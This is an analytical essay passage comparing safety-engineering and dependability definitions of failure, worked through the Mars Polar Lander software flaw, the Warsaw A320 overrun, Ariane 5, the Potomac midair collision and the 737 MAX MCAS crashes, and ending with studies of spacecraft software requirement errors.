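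The two traditions rank their remedies differently. Fault tolerance is central to the dependability tradition, and much of it relies on redundancy. Dulac and colleagues place redundancy and added protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and would rather eliminate the hazard. Rushby suggests that each tradition suits the machines it developed around. An aircraft isn't safe in flight without its flight controls, so they have to keep working. For a weapon, the most important thing is to rule out one particular event, its going off by accident.

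### Software that cannot fail

Some engineers go further than Leveson and insist that software cannot fail at all. They argue that software is pure design, so it can contain errors but cannot break. The blog Entropic Thoughts adopts this view while admitting that it is controversial.

In *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a 2015 exchange on a mailing list about system safety, Holloway (2015), an engineer at NASA, suggested that the claim is correct if "fail" means "wear out". A program that handles an input properly today will handle it properly tomorrow in the same environment. He added that this may hold strictly only for some kinds of software. So far the disagreement is about the word "fail", and people can end it by saying "wear out" instead.

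The dispute goes beyond vocabulary when someone concludes that software has no failure rate. Ladkin (2015), a computer scientist taking part in the exchange, complained that at least two people on the list had concluded this, which would make a whole field of research meaningless. The batch reactor shows why the conclusion doesn't follow. If one alarm in sixty comes at the dangerous stage, and the plant has six alarms a year, the computer will freeze the cooling at the wrong moment about once in ten years. The program behaves the same way every time, but the timing of the alarms is a matter of chance. The rate matters to the neighbours whether they call it a rate of software failures or a rate of accidents. Ladkin notes that the taxonomy gives software reliability a clear meaning but doesn't determine how to measure it.

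### How the vocabulary changes the counts

The 2004 slides *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, give rough shares for the causes of failures, excluding malicious ones. In computer systems such as back-end servers and electronic switching, development faults cause about 60 per cent of failures, people's mistakes in using or maintaining the system about 20 per cent, and physical faults the rest. In larger controlled systems, such as airliners and the telephone network, development faults cause 15 to 20 per cent and people's mistakes 40 to 50 per cent.

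According to a footnote, closer analysis often traces people's mistakes back to development faults, which weakens that contrast. If half of these mistakes in the larger systems were reclassified as development faults, the share of development faults would rise from 15–20 per cent to roughly 35–45 per cent.

The 60 per cent figure isn't evidence for Leveson's claim about requirements either. Development faults include everything that goes wrong while a system is designed and built, so a programmer's typing mistake is grouped with a missing requirement. Leveson would separate them, because a mistyped program doesn't meet its specification, while a program that follows a bad specification does. The figures also count failures of every severity, most of which probably hurt nobody.

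Suppose investigators examine 100 accidents. In 70, a component broke its specification, and in 25 of those the component was a program with a coding mistake. In the other 30, every component met its specification but the specifications were bad. Leveson would report that 30 per cent happened without a component failure. Someone using the taxonomy could report that all 100 involved a system failure and that development faults caused 55, counting the 25 coding mistakes and the 30 cases of bad specifications. Both reports would be correct, but anyone who took the 55 as a measure of Leveson's component-interaction accidents would nearly double their number.

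An investigator can avoid the problem by recording whether each component met its written specification and whether that specification described what the system needed. Readers could then count failures under either vocabulary. A record that notes only whether "a failure" occurred is of little use to anyone who doesn't know which vocabulary its author used.

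## The investigation of the Mars Polar Lander loss

Leveson's leading example of an accident in which no part failed is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999. Investigators published the logic of its landing software and the requirements behind it, so readers can check whether the parts met their written specifications. The published material mostly supports her view that no part failed, but the conclusion depends on which of two requirements documents counts as the software's specification. The investigators also had no data from the descent to test their explanation.

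The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission, and Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft. The spacecraft was apparently working normally when it reached Mars and turned to the angle for entering the atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth. Controllers expected its next signal about 36 minutes later, from the Martian surface, but none came. Two small probes called Deep Space 2, which had travelled on the same carrier and were due to strike the surface some 60 kilometres away, also sent no signal.

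JPL appointed a review board under John Casani, with members from the laboratory, industry and universities. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) contains its findings. The board had little evidence and had not expected to find even a probable cause, but in the end it had "little doubt" that the software had switched off the descent engines while the lander was still 40 metres up.

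### The touchdown logic

The lander came down first on a parachute and then on twelve small rocket engines. Its three legs unfolded while it was still hanging from the parachute. Each leg held a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The engines might overturn the lander if they ran for more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown, so the designers made the first leg to touch the ground trigger the shutdown.

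About twelve minutes before the lander was due to reach 40 metres, the flight computer began reading each sensor 100 times a second, or once every ten milliseconds. For each leg it stored the latest two readings, a touchdown flag and a note of the sensor's health. On every pass the program did the following:

1. It moved the current reading into the place of the previous one and took a new reading.
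2. If both readings were "on", it set the leg's touchdown flag to "yes". Otherwise it left the flag alone.
3. If the flag was "yes", the sensor's health was "good" and the program had permission to stop the engines, it stopped them.

A separate routine gave permission. It ran once, when the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres, and checked the sensors first. Because the lander was still in the air, the routine marked a sensor "failed" if its latest two readings were both "on", and the program ignored that sensor from then on.

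The fatal flaw was that once a flag was set to "yes", no line of the program reset it to "no". The table shows what happens when one leg's sensor gives a brief false signal as the leg swings out.

| Moment | Previous reading | Current reading | Touchdown flag | Sensor health | Permission to stop engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | off | off | no | good | no |
| Leg swings out | off | on | no | good | no |
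| Ten milliseconds later | on | on | yes | good | no |
| Leg settles | off | off | yes | good | no |
| Radar detects 40 metres | off | off | yes | good | yes |
| Next pass | off | off | yes | good | engines stop |

According to JPL, about 63 seconds passed between the end of leg deployment and the 40-metre mark. That was enough time for about 6,300 more readings of each sensor. Nearly all of them should have been "off", but they would not have changed the flag.

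At 40 metres the lander was descending at about 13 metres per second. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 metres per second squared, three eighths of Earth's, so with its engines off the lander would have hit the ground at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or roughly 22 metres per second. The planned landing speed was 2.4 metres per second, so the impact would have carried about eighty times the energy of the planned landing.

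Engineers on the next lander, due for launch in 2001, fixed the problem by adding one line to the program. On every pass, the line set the flag to "no" just before the program compared the latest two readings, so that only those two could set it to "yes".

A plausibility check would also have worked. Even in free fall, the lander needed more than two seconds to cover 40 metres, so it could not have touched down within ten milliseconds of the radar detecting that height. The computer had both the radar and touchdown data but was not programmed to compare them.

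### A sensible reason for each part

NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), by a second group that oversaw the board's work, notes that sensors attached to moving machinery often produce false signals of this kind. The leg sensors gave one when the legs unfolded, then worked normally.

The computer read the sensors so early because sudden changes in the processor's workload had caused trouble on other missions, and the engineers wanted the workload to be steady before the lander entered the atmosphere. Requiring two "on" readings in a row protected the lander from a stray one.

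The health check was meant to catch a sensor stuck at "on". When engineers tested the software with a stuck sensor, the program marked it as bad, ignored it and stopped the engines when another leg signalled a real touchdown. JPL says this gave them some confidence in the software. But the check looked only at the latest two readings. A working sensor that gave a false signal for a fiftieth of a second and then recovered could therefore destroy the lander, although one that broke during leg deployment and stayed "on" would have done no harm.

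Requiring more consecutive "on" readings would not have been an easy fix. A false signal of 33 milliseconds can produce four such readings, so the program would have had to require five in a row to ignore it. At a real touchdown, the fifth reading would come 40 to 50 milliseconds after contact, using up nearly all the time allowed for stopping the engines.

### How long the false signals lasted

Whether the flag changed to "yes" depended on how long the signal lasted. Engineers had unfolded the legs many times on an engineering model and on the lander itself, and JPL gives mean signal durations of 5 to 33 milliseconds. Six tests produced no false signal, but the investigators suspected a problem with the sensor or the leg in those tests.

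The engineering model also may not have behaved like the flight lander, because its legs had been through many tests, while the flight legs had unfolded only twice before reaching Mars. The investigators therefore unfolded all three legs of the 2001 lander twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures.

A signal must last at least ten milliseconds to cover two readings, and one of twenty or more always does. If a signal lasts *d* milliseconds, with *d* between 10 and 20, the first reading comes *t* milliseconds after it starts, where *t* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The next reading comes at *t* + 10, when the sensor is still "on" if *t* is less than *d* − 10. The chance of two "on" readings is therefore (*d* − 10)/10.

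| Leg | First test | Chance of two readings | Second test | Chance of two readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 12 ms | 0.2 | 16 ms | 0.6 |
| 120 degrees | 26.5 ms | 1 | 12 ms | 0.2 |
| 240 degrees | 7.3 ms | 0 | 25 ms | 1 |

Each test included one signal long enough to stop the engines regardless of its timing. JPL also counts the 16-millisecond signal as a trigger, although according to the formula it was only more likely than not to have stopped them.

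Six measurements allow only a rough estimate of the risk in the real descent. If each is an equally good guide to how any leg would behave, the average chance that a leg produces a signal that would stop the engines is 3.0/6, or one half. If the legs behave independently, the chance that none of the three produces such a signal is one in eight, so the lander had about a seven in eight chance of its engines shutting down at 40 metres. The earlier tests raise this estimate, since JPL reports that most of them produced signals that would have stopped the engines.

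The board's wording varies more than the arithmetic. In its list of possible failures, the board describes a false touchdown signal from at least one leg as "almost a certainty", but in the detailed section it describes a premature shutdown only as "likely".

The estimate also shows a drawback of having three sensors. If one failed to detect the ground, either of the others could still stop the engines, but a false signal from any of the three could also stop them too early. On these figures, a lander that relied on a single leg's sensor would have had a one-half chance of an early shutdown.

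### The sentence that disappeared

Lockheed Martin and JPL had foreseen that early sensor data might be unreliable. A September 1996 change to the system requirements set three rules for the touchdown sensors. The computer was to read them 100 times a second, starting before entry. It was to test each sensor before relying on it and ignore any that appeared to have failed. It was to recognise a touchdown from two successive readings of a single sensor. The first rule also specified that use of the data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface". Engineers later changed the 12 metres to 40.

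JPL explains that the restriction was meant to guard against failed sensors and possible false signals, though the restriction's text mentioned neither. The software specification, from which the programmers worked, reproduced everything except that sentence.

The program seems to have met what remained of its specification. One clause called for a landing event after two successive "on" readings from any sensor that had passed its health check, but did not state when those readings had to occur. The sensor had passed its check and produced two such readings, so the clause was satisfied even though the readings were a minute old.

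JPL says the omission "may have" led the designers to let the flag change before 40 metres and to see no need to reset it. Keeping the sentence might not have saved the lander. The program did hold back the shutdown command until 40 metres, and a programmer could honestly have believed that storing a reading was not the same as using it. An instruction to discard every earlier signal, because the legs give false ones when they unfold, would have been much harder to misread.

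Leveson draws a similar lesson in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, citing the JPL board's speculation that designers or reviewers who knew the reason for the restriction might have noticed it was missing. She also complains that engineering standards often forbid requirements about what software must *not* do, although most safety constraints are easiest to express that way.

The lander's documents fit her complaint closely. The system requirements prohibited the use of failed sensors and of early data. The software specification reworded the first prohibition as a rule to use "good" sensors and omitted the second.

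### Missed chances to find the flaw

On 16 June 1997, engineers unfolded a landing leg in a component test and recorded the false signal, but nobody recognised its importance. On 30 June, a group went through the touchdown code line by line. The engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. JPL thinks he would probably have known about the signal and could have told the programmers.

JPL writes that the signal was "understood", but also that the software designers and systems engineers were unaware of it. Both can be true if only the people who worked on the legs understood it. The board suspects that the leg team was slow to pass on its results, and that the software team may not have told the leg team how the program detected a landing. The board adds that even a systems engineer who knew about the signal might have felt reassured, because the requirements already barred the use of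 early data.

The programmers' own tests could not have helped, since those tests checked the software against its specification and the relevant sentence was missing.

A full test on 4 June 1998 came closer to finding the flaw. Technicians unfolded the lander's legs with the flight software running, then pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing. The software registered no touchdown either time because the sensors had been wired from a drawing that contained an error. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads again, and this time the computer registered a touchdown. Pushing on a footpad shows that the sensor's signal can reach the computer, but only unfolding the legs produces the false signal, and the technicians did not unfold them again. JPL says that repeating the test "might have" exposed the flaw.

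The last chance to catch the problem before the landing came in the autumn of 1999. After NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter that September, more than fifty senior JPL specialists built a fault tree for the Polar Lander's landing. According to JPL, the tree included a premature trigger of the touchdown sensor. Lockheed Martin's description of the software's design and testing left the specialists with no concerns, and they issued their final report two days before the landing.

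This counts against Leveson's view, in the same paper, that fault trees are not very effective against design errors. The specialists identified the right event using a fault tree, but then accepted a description of the program when they needed to examine the program itself. The board's later work also counts against this view, since investigators read the code for the lander's radio timer because of a fault tree and found an unrelated mistake there.

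Tight budgets probably made such gaps more likely. The board found that much of the development staff had worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and that many important technical areas had only one person each. It blamed these conditions for a breakdown in communication between groups. The independent team estimated that the project, which included the orbiter, was underfunded by at least 30 per cent.

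An engineer eventually found the flaw by accident. During a test on the 2001 lander, he pressed the button that simulated touchdown too early in the sequence. He noticed his error and let go, but the engines still shut down prematurely. His brief press had imitated the sensor signal caused by the unfolding legs. The planned tests had covered a sensor that stayed on, but not one that turned on and then off again.

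### Whether any component failed

Several official descriptions of the flaw, published within about a year of one another, differ on where it lay. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000) has the heading "Software Design Did Not Include Protection for Spurious Signals", and the team's summary adds that no software requirement called for clearing such signals. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001), an entry in the agency's collection of lessons learned, also records that neither the specification nor the test plans required a check for immunity to brief signals.

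However, the JPL board wrote in its list of possible failures that the software was meant to ignore early signals but "was not properly implemented". Casani (2000) repeated those words to Congress in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

| Source | Account of the flaw | Did the software meet its specification? |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's independent team | No requirement told the software to clear false signals. | Yes |
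| NASA's 2001 lesson | The specification and test plans did not cover brief signals. | Yes |
| JPL, section on the software | The altitude restriction never reached the software specification. | Yes by the software specification, probably not by the system requirements |
| JPL, list of possible failures, and Casani | Software meant to ignore early signals was "not properly implemented". | No, if "implemented" has its usual meaning |

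The sources probably agree on the facts. Casani chaired the board and was a consultant to the independent team, and the first three accounts came out within five weeks. "Not properly implemented" may be a loose way of saying that the program did not do what people intended. Still, someone classifying accidents from the testimony alone would reasonably call this a programming error, while a reader of the independent team's report would call it a requirements error.

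Leveson's account in her 2011 book goes further than any of the official ones. She writes that the software engineers "were told" that such signals would indicate a landing, and that the legs and the software both performed as their requirements specified. In a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, she generalises the point, reporting that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she had studied over forty years came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. Whenever somebody blamed the program's logic, she found that the flaw stemmed from inadequate requirements.

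That rule is hard to refute, because one more sentence in the specification could have forbidden almost any mistake in a program. For the lander, she has better evidence than the rule, because the board printed the two documents side by side and readers can see that the sentence is missing from one of them.

But a critic could point to the system requirements, which did contain the restriction. JPL also writes that the flight software "is also required to protect against a premature touchdown signal". The software did not meet these requirements, and by Leveson's own definition a component that cannot meet its requirements has failed. Her reading holds if a component's requirements are the ones its builders received, which is the more natural choice when judging whether the programmers did their job. In the dependability taxonomy, the missing sentence is a specification fault, and the software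 failed under either document because its function never included stopping the engines in mid-air.

The case for the sensors is easier to make but less well documented. They violated nothing in the requirements excerpts that JPL published, but those excerpts don't specify whether the sensors could give a false signal or how long one might last. The board recommended that future projects document the characteristics of every signal that reaches the software.

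### A cause without a recording

Investigators could only infer how the lander crashed, because it sent no data on its way down. To save money, the project had paid only for what contributed directly to a safe landing, which excluded a radio link during the descent. JPL calls this decision defensible for the project but indefensible for the Mars programme, which had more landers to build.

The board considered 33 ways the mission could have failed and classed seven as plausible, meaning that the design, tests and flight data gave no good reason to dismiss them. Besides the premature engine shutdown, they included loss of control from shifting fuel, ground too steep or rocky to land on, a heat shield holed by a tiny meteoroid, and a parachute that settled on top of the lander. The board found compelling evidence only for the shutdown but could not rule out the others. NASA's independent team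 concluded that a premature shutdown was almost certain if the lander got as far as firing its descent engines.

The loss of the two probes is another reason for caution, because a flaw in the lander's touchdown software cannot explain it. A failure of the lander to separate from the carrier could explain all three losses, since the probes could not have been released either. The board found that the separation circuits had worked in tests before launch, and judged this explanation unlikely but impossible to exclude. The independent team thought that the probes had not been tested enough and were not ready for launch, so a separate cause for their loss would be less of a coincidence.

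None of this casts doubt on the flaw in the program, which investigators could see in the code and which the 2001 lander reproduced on the ground. Even if the Mars Polar Lander was lost earlier for some other reason, its legs and software were a dangerous combination that had passed every review. The case shows how working parts can combine badly, but it does not establish that an accident happened this way, so a count of accidents without failed parts should list the lander as probable. Leveson's paper on spacecraft accidents describes the cause as unknown and the shutdown as the most likely scenario. Her 2011 book expresses this caution only through the word "attributed".

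## Other accident investigations in which parts worked as designed

The Mars Polar Lander sent no data during its descent, but flight recorders or telemetry captured the last minutes of several other accidents in which working parts are thought to have interacted unsafely. Official investigators could compare those recordings with the designs, so readers can check whether any part failed to meet its specification and whether a more reliable part would have helped.

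### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an earth embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) includes a second-by-second record of the landing.

An A320 slows down in three ways. Spoilers rise from the wings to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway, thrust reversers turn the engines' push forwards, and brakes act on the wheels. Spoilers and reversers can be deadly in the air. In 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 broke up over Thailand after a reverser opened in flight, killing all 223 people on board. The A320's computers therefore released each device only under certain conditions:

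- The spoilers needed a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each main landing gear leg, or wheels on both legs turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers needed both legs to be compressed.
- The brakes normally needed the wheels on both legs to be turning at a set fraction of a speed that the computer calculated.

A storm front was crossing the airport. Earlier crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in wind, so the pilots added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The tower reported a wind mostly from the right, and the pilot banked to the right to counter it. By then the wind was blowing from behind, and the aircraft touched down on one landing gear leg.

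| Time | Distance from start of runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right wheels touch down |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Pilot has selected full reverse, without effect |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left leg compresses |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully raised |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers at full power |
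| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |

The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the left leg compressed. The commission calculated that the aircraft would have needed about 310 metres more to stop.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, points out that judging whether a computer's behaviour mattered in an accident requires numbers. The aircraft slowed at an average of about 2 metres per second squared once its braking systems were enabled. As a rough estimate, if it had slowed at that rate from the first touchdown, at 170 knots or 87.5 metres per second, it would have needed 87.5² / (2 × 2), or about 1,900 metres, and would have stopped roughly 100 metres before the end of the runway. The nine-second delay probably made the difference between stopping on the runway and overrunning it, but only because the aircraft had landed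 so fast and so far along.

The commission found that the aircraft was serviceable and that its computers followed their logic. Three of the four main tyres were badly worn, which may have helped them slide on the water. But the commission estimated that the aircraft would have left the runway even without the loss of grip near the end, at 65 knots instead of 72. More reliable sensors would not have helped either, because the existing ones correctly detected that the left landing gear leg was not compressed.

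The designers had enforced the safety constraint that spoilers and reversers must not work in the air, but not the constraint that they must work promptly on the ground. The system used the load on both landing gear legs to judge whether the aircraft was on the ground, and for nine seconds it failed to detect that the aircraft had landed. The crew could not override it.

The pilots, though, landed with an 18-knot tailwind when the manual allowed 10. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and said the braking logic had affected those decisions. No equipment failed in Warsaw, but Leveson's control model also includes people, and the pilots did not meet their specification.

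### Ariane 5 flight 501

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, less than 40 seconds after lift-off. An inquiry board led by the French mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions published its report that July.

Ariane 5 had two identical inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's movement and sent the results to the main computer that steered it. One was active and the other ran as a backup. Much of their software came from the earlier Ariane 4. One routine aligned the unit before launch but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, because Ariane 4's engineers had wanted to be able to resume a countdown quickly after a late halt. On Ariane 5, the routine did nothing useful after lift-off.

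About 30 seconds into the flight, the routine tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, but the number exceeded that format's maximum of 32,767. The backup unit shut itself down, and the active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply, and the air tore it apart at an altitude of nearly 4 kilometres.

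The programmers had known that seven such conversions could overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast. The project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the units' requirements, so nobody used it to check the old reasoning.

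The specification also required a unit to stop its processor after any such error. The board wrote that the supplier was "only following the specification given to it". Ariane is therefore a much clearer example of parts working as designed than the batch reactor or Warsaw. The dependability taxonomy would still count both units as having failed, because they stopped providing guidance.

The backup unit guarded against random hardware faults, but the overflow came from the trajectory and the software, which both units shared, so better electronics would not have prevented it. The design lacked a constraint that the steering computer must receive valid measurements throughout the flight, or at least detect when it wasn't receiving them. The board concluded that a realistic test with the new trajectory could have exposed the problem on the ground.

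### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. Its announcement, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), describes failures by the Army and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control. The aircraft were mostly working as designed.

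The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. Aircraft landing on the airport's runway 33 cross that path. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), estimates that a helicopter at 200 feet over the bank would have been about 75 feet below an aircraft on the normal approach. The gap was smaller further out over the river.

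FAA staff testified that they had not designed the helicopter routes to keep helicopters and airplanes apart, but most of the Army pilots the NTSB interviewed assumed that the altitude limit did so. One had flown Route 4 about two hundred times and had met traffic for runway 33 fewer than ten times. The tower had told him to wait each time. No written procedure required controllers to do this, so separation depended on their habit.

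The aircraft collided at 278 feet. The helicopter's barometric altimeter, which works out height from air pressure, probably showed about 100 feet less, so the crew thought they were below the altitude limit. The NTSB found similar altimeter errors in other Black Hawks from the same battalion.

In a test flight, the Army put the instrument's own permitted error at 20 to 45 feet. Airflow around a Black Hawk with external fuel tanks, like the one in the accident, added about 50 feet, and warm air on the day of the test added another 36. The instrument and airflow errors alone total 70 to 95 feet, so an altimeter within its tolerances could use up nearly all of the 75-foot gap or exceed it. Pilots were also allowed to stray 100 feet from their intended altitude. The checks before take-off could not reveal the airflow error because the main rotor wasn't turning.

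Just under two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that a jet was circling to runway 33. The word "circling" did not come through on their radio. The instructor pilot replied that he had the aircraft in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye. The NTSB thinks he was probably looking at one of several other aircraft lined up for a different runway.

An alert sounded in the control tower 26 seconds before the collision. Such alerts were common there, and they sounded the same however serious the conflict was. The controller asked whether the helicopter crew could see the jet, then told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a transmit button for 0.8 seconds at that moment and blocked the instruction.

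The jet's collision-avoidance system announced "Traffic, traffic" about 19 seconds before impact. At higher altitudes, it could also have told the pilots to climb or descend, but its designers had suppressed those instructions below 900 feet during a descent because early versions had reacted to aircraft waiting on the ground. The jet was at about 450 feet, and its pilots had been trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic announcement alone. Newer transponders, the devices that report an aircraft's identity and height, can signal that an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody had lowered the 900-foot threshold. In the NTSB's simulations, a newer system with a lower threshold reduced the risk of a collision by more than 90 per cent.

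**Faulty parts.** A broken solder joint made the helicopter's transponder send the wrong identity code, and wrong settings stopped the helicopter from broadcasting its satellite-derived position. The NTSB concluded that neither fault contributed, because radar was still tracking the helicopter and the jet had no equipment to receive the missing broadcast. Better radio reception might have let the crew hear "circling", but the NTSB did not establish why the reception was poor.

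A more reliable altimeter would not have helped, because the one on board was probably within its specification. A more accurate one might have helped, since a crew flying 100 feet lower would probably have passed narrowly under the jet, but it would have required a change to the specification. Banning helicopters from that stretch of Route 4 while aircraft were using runway 33 would have kept the helicopter and the jet much further apart. The NTSB urged the FAA to adopt this rule in March 2025, and the FAA removed the stretch from its charts three days later.

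People and organisations had also departed from their own rules. The FAA could not document the annual reviews of the helicopter chart that its own order required, and the controller did not give the jet's crew a required warning. If these count as component failures, the Potomac collision was not an accident in which every component worked, but the argument that the route itself was dangerous is just as strong.

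### The Boeing 737 MAX

A component did fail in the first of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. Boeing had added it so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS read that angle from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

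Indonesian investigators found that the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read 21 degrees too high. A repair shop had set it wrongly, and mechanics had fitted it the day before the crash. On 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times after take-off from Jakarta. The captain repeatedly trimmed it back up, but the software started again five seconds after each correction. About twelve minutes after take-off, the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people.

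On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, while the right one showed about 15. The pilots switched off the electric trim, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the false reading, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably broken the sensor's vane.

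Correct sensor readings would have prevented both crashes, whereas the Ariane failure could have happened with every unit in perfect order. But a sensor on the outside of an aircraft will sometimes break, and no manufacturer can rule out bird strikes. The fault was therefore foreseeable, yet the design allowed it to trigger repeated commands to dive.

The flight before the Lion Air crash shows how much the outcome depended on what happened after the sensor failed. The same aircraft had the same faulty sensor, and MCAS pushed its nose down too. The crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta. Of these three flights with a false reading, two crashed. P(accident | F), the probability of an accident given a failed part, was very high, and better sensors would not have changed it.

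The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also acts only once for each steep-angle event, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. As long as both sensors don't go wrong in the same way at once, the aircraft is much safer than before, even though the sensors are no more reliable.

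MCAS followed its requirements, but they did not include the constraint that one false reading must never push the nose down further than the pilots could correct. The crashes therefore support Leveson's claim about flawed requirements, as her F-18 example does, but not her claim about accidents in which nothing failed.

### What the cases cannot show

Whether these accidents happened "without component failure" depends largely on what counts as a component. If only equipment and software count, Warsaw, Ariane and probably the Potomac qualify. If people and organisations count too, only Ariane does. Neither result can be used to estimate how common such accidents are, since engineers discuss these cases because they are striking. A crash caused by a cracked engine part is less surprising, so books about systems rarely devote a chapter to one.

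An accident report also contains little information about the times the same design worked. The A320 that crashed in Warsaw had made more than 6,700 flights, but that number doesn't show how often the logic delayed braking without causing harm. An engineer deciding whether to change the logic would want to know, because loosening it might prevent overruns but make it more likely that a reverser opens in the air.

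The Potomac report is a partial exception. The NTSB counted 4,067 occasions between January 2018 and February 2025 when helicopters on Route 4 or the adjoining Route 1 came within 1,000 feet of an aeroplane, including 348 when they came within 500 feet. On the northern part of Route 4, 260 of 523 helicopter flights exceeded the altitude limit at some point. The danger was routine long before the collision, and it nearly always passed without harm, which helps to explain why so many people tolerated it.

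Hindsight is another difficulty, because a missing constraint is easy to spot after a crash. The Potomac report is again stronger than most, because controllers had recognized the danger beforehand. After a near-collision at the same place in 2013, a group of them proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. They later asked the FAA to mark the location as a hotspot on the chart, but the FAA declined because its rules reserved hotspots for dangers on the ground.

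None of this can show whether accidents without component failure are becoming more common. In 1956, long before software became important, two working airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, because neither crew saw the other aircraft in time. A 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people and led the FAA to require collision-avoidance systems on large airliners. Those systems have made such collisions rarer, so software has probably helped reduce at least one type of interaction accident.

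The nearest thing to a suitable dataset may be the standard list of accident categories that an international aviation team maintains and Boeing uses in its yearly statistics on jet accidents. The list has one category for engine failures and another for failures of other components, but the second also includes software errors, so it mixes parts that broke with programs that met their specifications. Boeing also gives each accident only one main category, so a crash that begins with a bad sensor can be listed under "loss of control", where a reader looking for component failures would miss it.

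No public dataset seems to classify accidents over several decades by whether every part met its specification. Researchers could build one by applying the same rule to a random sample of old investigation reports. They would have to decide in advance whether pilots and regulators count as parts, and they would need an "unknown" category, since many older reports probably don't include the specifications.

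## Records of software defects: are dangerous errors mostly in the requirements?

Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX both fit Leveson's second claim, that accidents involving software come mostly from flawed requirements and seldom from programmers' mistakes. But people write about those accidents because they are instructive. Engineers also keep routine records of software errors, including the ordinary ones, and several researchers have sorted such records by cause. Flawed requirements account for a substantial share of the errors in all of these studies, though the size of that share depends on what the researchers counted and how they decided whether an error lay in the requirements or in the program.

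### Errors found while testing Voyager and Galileo

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical, embedded systems*, studied 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. At this late stage, engineers run the finished programs together and with the rest of the machine. Lutz called an error safety-related if its effects could have been significant or catastrophic. Voyager had 87 of these errors and Galileo 122, together 54 per cent of the total. Neither spacecraft carried people, so the danger was mainly to the mission.

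For each error, according to the blogger acolyer's post on the paper, Lutz identified what was wrong with the program, then the human mistake behind it, and then the weakness in the project that made the mistake likely. For the gas heater, the three findings might be that the program doesn't spark while the sensor is hot, that its author didn't know the sensor's signal lingers, and that nobody had passed on the sensor's data sheet.

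The first step gave four kinds of fault:

- *Behavioural faults*, in which the software had a function but it worked wrongly, made up 52 per cent of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo.
- *Operating faults* were omissions, often of a check that incoming data were reasonable.
- *Conditional faults* were nearly always wrong values in a condition or limit. Of these, 73 per cent were safety-related, compared with 54 per cent of all the errors.
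- *Interface faults* were wrong interactions with other parts of the system.

About half of the dangerous errors were programs that did not do what their functional requirements prescribed, but the second step suggests that the programmers were less at fault than this implies. For the first three kinds of fault, the main human mistake was failing to recognise or understand the requirements. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between the programmers and the systems engineers.

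At the third step, the most common weakness behind the functional faults was a requirement that nobody had identified. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising requirements. Lutz concluded that safety-related errors tend to originate in inadequate requirements, while other errors more often come from the design stage.

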